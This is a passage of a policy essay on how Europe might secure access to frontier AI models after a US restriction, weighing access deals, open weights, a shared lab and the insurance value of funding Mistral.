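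Junestrand admitted to Politico that it was of course a competitive disadvantage that European customers wait longer than American ones for the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*, reports that he also thinks sovereignty matters for energy, defence and infrastructure, but that in business software he calls it an excuse for companies "not bold enough to compete globally". But if trains and payments come to run on a few models, those models start to look like infrastructure, and his exception would cover them.

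Bruegel's reasoning implies that Europe could wait for other developers to catch up, but waiting would be harder for a bank under attack than for an accounts department. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) proposes a European corporation to buy and stockpile critical raw materials, because Europe relies on China for more than 80% of many of them. Europe could also stockpile AI models for the price of some hard drives, but only those with open weights.

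### Bargaining for guaranteed access

Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, calls total technological sovereignty an illusion but doesn't want Europe to resign itself to being a vassal. Many people in this debate would agree but differ on which technologies selective sovereignty should cover.

One proposal is for Europe to trade for access to American models. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that a group of AI experts published on 11 June, the day before the US order, recommends working with American companies on new data centres, on terms that keep the sites under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier models. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has proposed a variant in which Europe combines its industrial data and expertise with American models, which would give it something the American labs want.

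A deal of this kind could keep the developers from neglecting Europeans. A company could promise to release models in Europe on the same day as in America and reserve computing capacity for European customers. Owning an expensive building in Europe that it couldn't move would also give the company a reason to keep serving them.

It would not protect them against another order like the one in June, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. A promise from the US government would offer more protection, though a later president could drop it. To make the deal safer, Europe could ask for a copy of the weights, which a European operator would hold and use if access ended, but the developers and the US government would probably both refuse.

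In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, objects mainly to the suggestion that Europe should accept almost any terms to get the latest models, and less to the claim that it needs them. In an earlier reply to Leicht, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, she argued that tying European industry to the American labs would lead to further capture. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* calls the scenario incoherent because it dramatises the danger of an American "valve" and then recommends more American infrastructure in exchange for a vague promise.

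These objections apply more to a bad deal than to deals in general. American companies want European sites and electricity, and it would be odd for Europe to grant them permits and subsidies without asking for access to their models in return. Industrial data is a worse thing to trade, because Europe can't take it back once a lab has trained on it.

### Open weights and a rehearsed switch

A company can prepare for a cut-off without waiting for governments. KIberblick suggests judging a dependence by what it would cost to end it. It advises teams to put a layer of code between their software and the model, write instructions and tests that don't rely on one provider, and name a substitute they could run themselves. Public bodies can also prepare through their contracts, by not naming a product in a tender and by agreeing exit terms in advance.

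This is cheap, and it protects against the most likely problems, such as a sudden order, a price rise or the retirement of an old model. Joe Tsai of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, told a conference in Turin that open source is Europe's only way to AI independence. EU bodies are at least looking into it. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre have been testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones.

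The weakness, which Mensch names in his third step, is that a prepared company still depends on somebody else to publish the next model. One of the people who proposed a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory modelled on the physics centre in Geneva, now doubts any strategy that relies on open models, and wrote in a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent that the Chinese ones appear to be falling further behind the frontier. The size of the gap depends a lot on which tests are used, but if it is growing, a substitute that is adequate today will be less so each year.

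Plans for losing access to a foreign model may also fail in practice. A ministry could test its plan by switching off its American model for a day and seeing what stops working.

### Models for factories and robots

Bosch's Tanja Rückert and Black Forest Labs' Robin Rombach recommended something like this course in Berlin. It would give Europe products that American and Chinese companies might need, and therefore some bargaining power in a dispute. It would also keep the factories running, provided that the specialised models don't contain an American language model, but it wouldn't protect offices.

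One commenter on Silicon Continent would prefer governments to encourage firms such as ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and the defence company Helsing, rather than have public bodies compete directly with OpenAI. That would avoid the most expensive competition, but a specialist can lose its niche when general models improve. Kutylowski's company, DeepL, faces this problem because it built its business on a specialised translation model, and general-purpose models now translate well too.

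Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, doubts that Europe can separate robotics from language models. He wrote in reply to Mensch's essay that robots need exactly the same infrastructure and insights as large language models, according to Huxiu. If so, a country that gives up language models will also struggle with robots. "Exactly" is probably too strong, since a robot developer also needs data about movement and touch that no language model provides. But large computing clusters and people who know how to run them are useful for both.

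### A shared laboratory, or one in reserve

Europe could also pool its money. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. That minimum is well under half the size of Mistral Large 4, though size alone doesn't determine quality. Huxiu finds it strange that the Commission ordered this model in June and then its president said in September that Europe doesn't need to build frontier models. The two are compatible if EUROPA is meant to be a useful public model and not a rival to Fable, but then it couldn't replace the best models if Europe lost access to them.

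A joint laboratory would spread the cost, and no single company could sell it or change its licence, but its members would have to agree on where to build it, who gets the chips and whether to publish the weights. Huxiu points to Gaia-X, an earlier European attempt to organise a sovereign cloud by committee. Most observers think Gaia-X fell far short. The co-author of the CERN proposal who commented on Silicon Continent no longer supports publicly funded competition at the frontier either.

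The partners needn't all be European. Von der Leyen named Canada and Britain as partners for evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers, work that is much easier to share than a training run. A coalition that trained a model together would have more money and researchers, but each member would depend on the others' export laws, and all of them would still be buying American chips.

Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, has published a cheaper proposal called "AI latency". Europe would keep the industry, institutions and talent to build a "good enough" model in a crisis, rather than keep a frontier model. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a latent power is a country that has no bomb but could build one quickly.

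A latent capacity to build frontier models would help in a long dispute. In a sudden one, Europe would have nothing for the first few months, since even a model like Large 4 takes that long to train. The larger difficulty is keeping people in practice. According to Huxiu, much of the valuable knowledge, such as how to schedule tens of thousands of chips or rescue a failed training run, never appears in papers. Researchers learn it by training models. To maintain a latent capacity, Europe would therefore still need at least one lab like Mistral that regularly trains large models.

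Sitzmann makes a similar argument for frontier labs in general, saying that young researchers learn there and some leave to start companies. But Mistral's founders learned their trade at the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta, so foreign labs can provide some of this training too. Huxiu replies that head offices elsewhere decide how much compute such a branch gets and whether it stays open.

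### Who gains from each answer

Mistral would gain directly if governments took Mensch's advice. About 75% of its sales are in Europe, and its customers already include the French armed forces and the government of Luxembourg, according to French Tech Journal. In May it was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year and spending €1 billion on research, so it needs customers and investors who believe in its future. Mensch told the French inquiry that one of Europe's weaknesses was its failure to use public procurement as a tool of industrial policy, according to *AI: Mensch’s Realism vs. Brussels’ Rhetoric* (Szczepanski, 2026). DeepL could also expect some of this government business.

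Junestrand's company, Legora, gains from cheap American models and would lose if governments told law firms or courts to buy European ones. But a strong European lab would also compete for Legora's business, which should lower the company's costs. His opposition to building one is therefore slightly better evidence than a direct competitor's would be. He may simply think the money would be wasted.

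People who take middle positions have interests too. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission adviser who wants Europe to concentrate on productivity, chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial software. Tsai's company makes open models. According to Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, *Europe 2031*, which favours incentives for American data centres, has contributors affiliated with Google DeepMind. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* compares users outside the United States and China to tenants whose landlord can cut them off, and it comes from a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

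Almost everyone who knows the industry in detail also earns a living from it, so excluding interested opinions would leave very few. It is more useful to look for arguments that hold up regardless of who makes them, and the claim that a European lab is a form of insurance can be quantified.

### What a European lab is worth as insurance

Huxiu compares Mistral to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Critics asked why Europe should duplicate GPS, which was free and belonged to an ally. Supporters replied that the US military controlled GPS, and the US deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Galileo was late and over budget, and it failed for several days in 2019, but Europe no longer has to accept whatever Washington offers. Huxiu guesses that having Mistral is likewise worth far more to Europe than €3 billion a year.

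The guess depends on how likely a long cut-off is and how much a good European lab would reduce the losses from one, and nobody knows either number. Dividing the lab's yearly cost by the loss it would prevent gives the yearly probability of a cut-off at which the lab breaks even. The table uses round figures and an EU economy of about €18 trillion.

| Loss the lab would prevent | Break-even probability if it costs €3 billion a year | If it costs €20 billion a year |
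|---|---|---|
| €18 billion (0.1% of GDP) | 17% | Never worth it as insurance |
| €90 billion (0.5%) | 3.3% | 22% |
| €180 billion (1%) | 1.7% | 11% |

Spending a few billion a year on a lab that would prevent a large loss is fairly easy to defend, even if a cut-off is unlikely, but spending twenty billion is much harder. Taxpayers would cover only part of either sum, because a working lab sells its services even in years without a cut-off and private investors cover much of its cost.

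However, the loss Mistral prevents may be small at the moment. Its Large 4 model scored below the best Chinese open-weight models in the autumn, so a company that lost its American supplier could already get a better model than Mistral's for free. Having Mistral as a fallback mainly helps if Chinese models become unavailable too, or if European rules or security worries keep companies from using them. That is quite plausible for a hospital or a defence contractor, though apparently not a concern for Ecosia.

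Galileo also has an advantage over Mistral because phones can use it alongside GPS without the user noticing. Companies could get closer to that with AI by regularly giving some of their work to a second, European model. This would give the European lab steady income and show early whether its model was good enough.

### When the supplier is in Paris

KIberblick observes that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris still belongs to someone else, just as one from San Francisco does. The French model comes under a different legal framework, which is a real advantage, but the supplier still makes the decisions. When KIberblick published this on 26 October, Mistral had announced Large 4 as an open-weight model but had not named a licence. Three days later, Mistral released the weights under stricter terms than those for Large 3, a mild version of what Mensch accuses foreign owners of doing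 to their users.

Mistral may keep a future model closed, raise its prices or sell its best capacity to a richer customer. Its co-founder Timothée Lacroix told a conference in June that "the goal is to be a global company", according to Fortune (2026). A foreign company might one day buy Mistral, though the French government would surely try to stop it.

Governments inside the EU can also put their own citizens first. In March 2020 Germany restricted exports of medical masks, even to other member states, and France requisitioned its supplies. Both gave way within weeks under pressure from the Commission. The episode suggests that a German company relying on a French supplier in an emergency would have no guarantee of fair treatment at first, but could appeal to shared laws and institutions, which Europeans could not do in June 2026.

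European governments that fund a lab or promise to buy from it could require it to publish its weights under an irrevocable licence or leave a copy with a public body. Those conditions would support Mensch's fourth step better than the company's location does. They would also make Mistral less profitable, so Mensch might prefer a purchase order without them.

### Would another frontier developer make AI more dangerous?

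Jo Caudron, a Belgian technology writer, wants Europe to leave the AI race partly because he sees it as a sprint towards the most powerful and potentially dangerous model. He would prefer a marathon towards useful ones. He also rejects the usual argument for competing, that someone else will build such a model anyway. He thinks no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order, itself included. That seems too confident, because countries have started ruinous wars before, and June's order showed that a government can use its control over AI without causing such a collapse.

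Von der Leyen wants to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the riskiest development. A better safety argument against building a European frontier lab is that each additional lab makes an agreement to do this harder to reach and easier to break. A European government that had just spent billions on catching up would also be reluctant to tell its own lab to stop.

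A lab that trails the leaders by many months, though, probably does little to speed them up. It also gives Europe people who understand how these systems work. Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise builds up across talent, capabilities and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Governments can acquire some of this expertise without training a model. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends that they hire AI experts at close to industry pay, which would help them test foreign models as well as their own.

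Mensch's case for inspecting, changing and keeping a model is strongest if Europeans can download its weights. But if Mistral trained a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5, publishing the weights would make it available to criminal groups too, and nobody could recall it. European officials would then face much the same choice as the US Commerce Department did in June, and might restrict the model.
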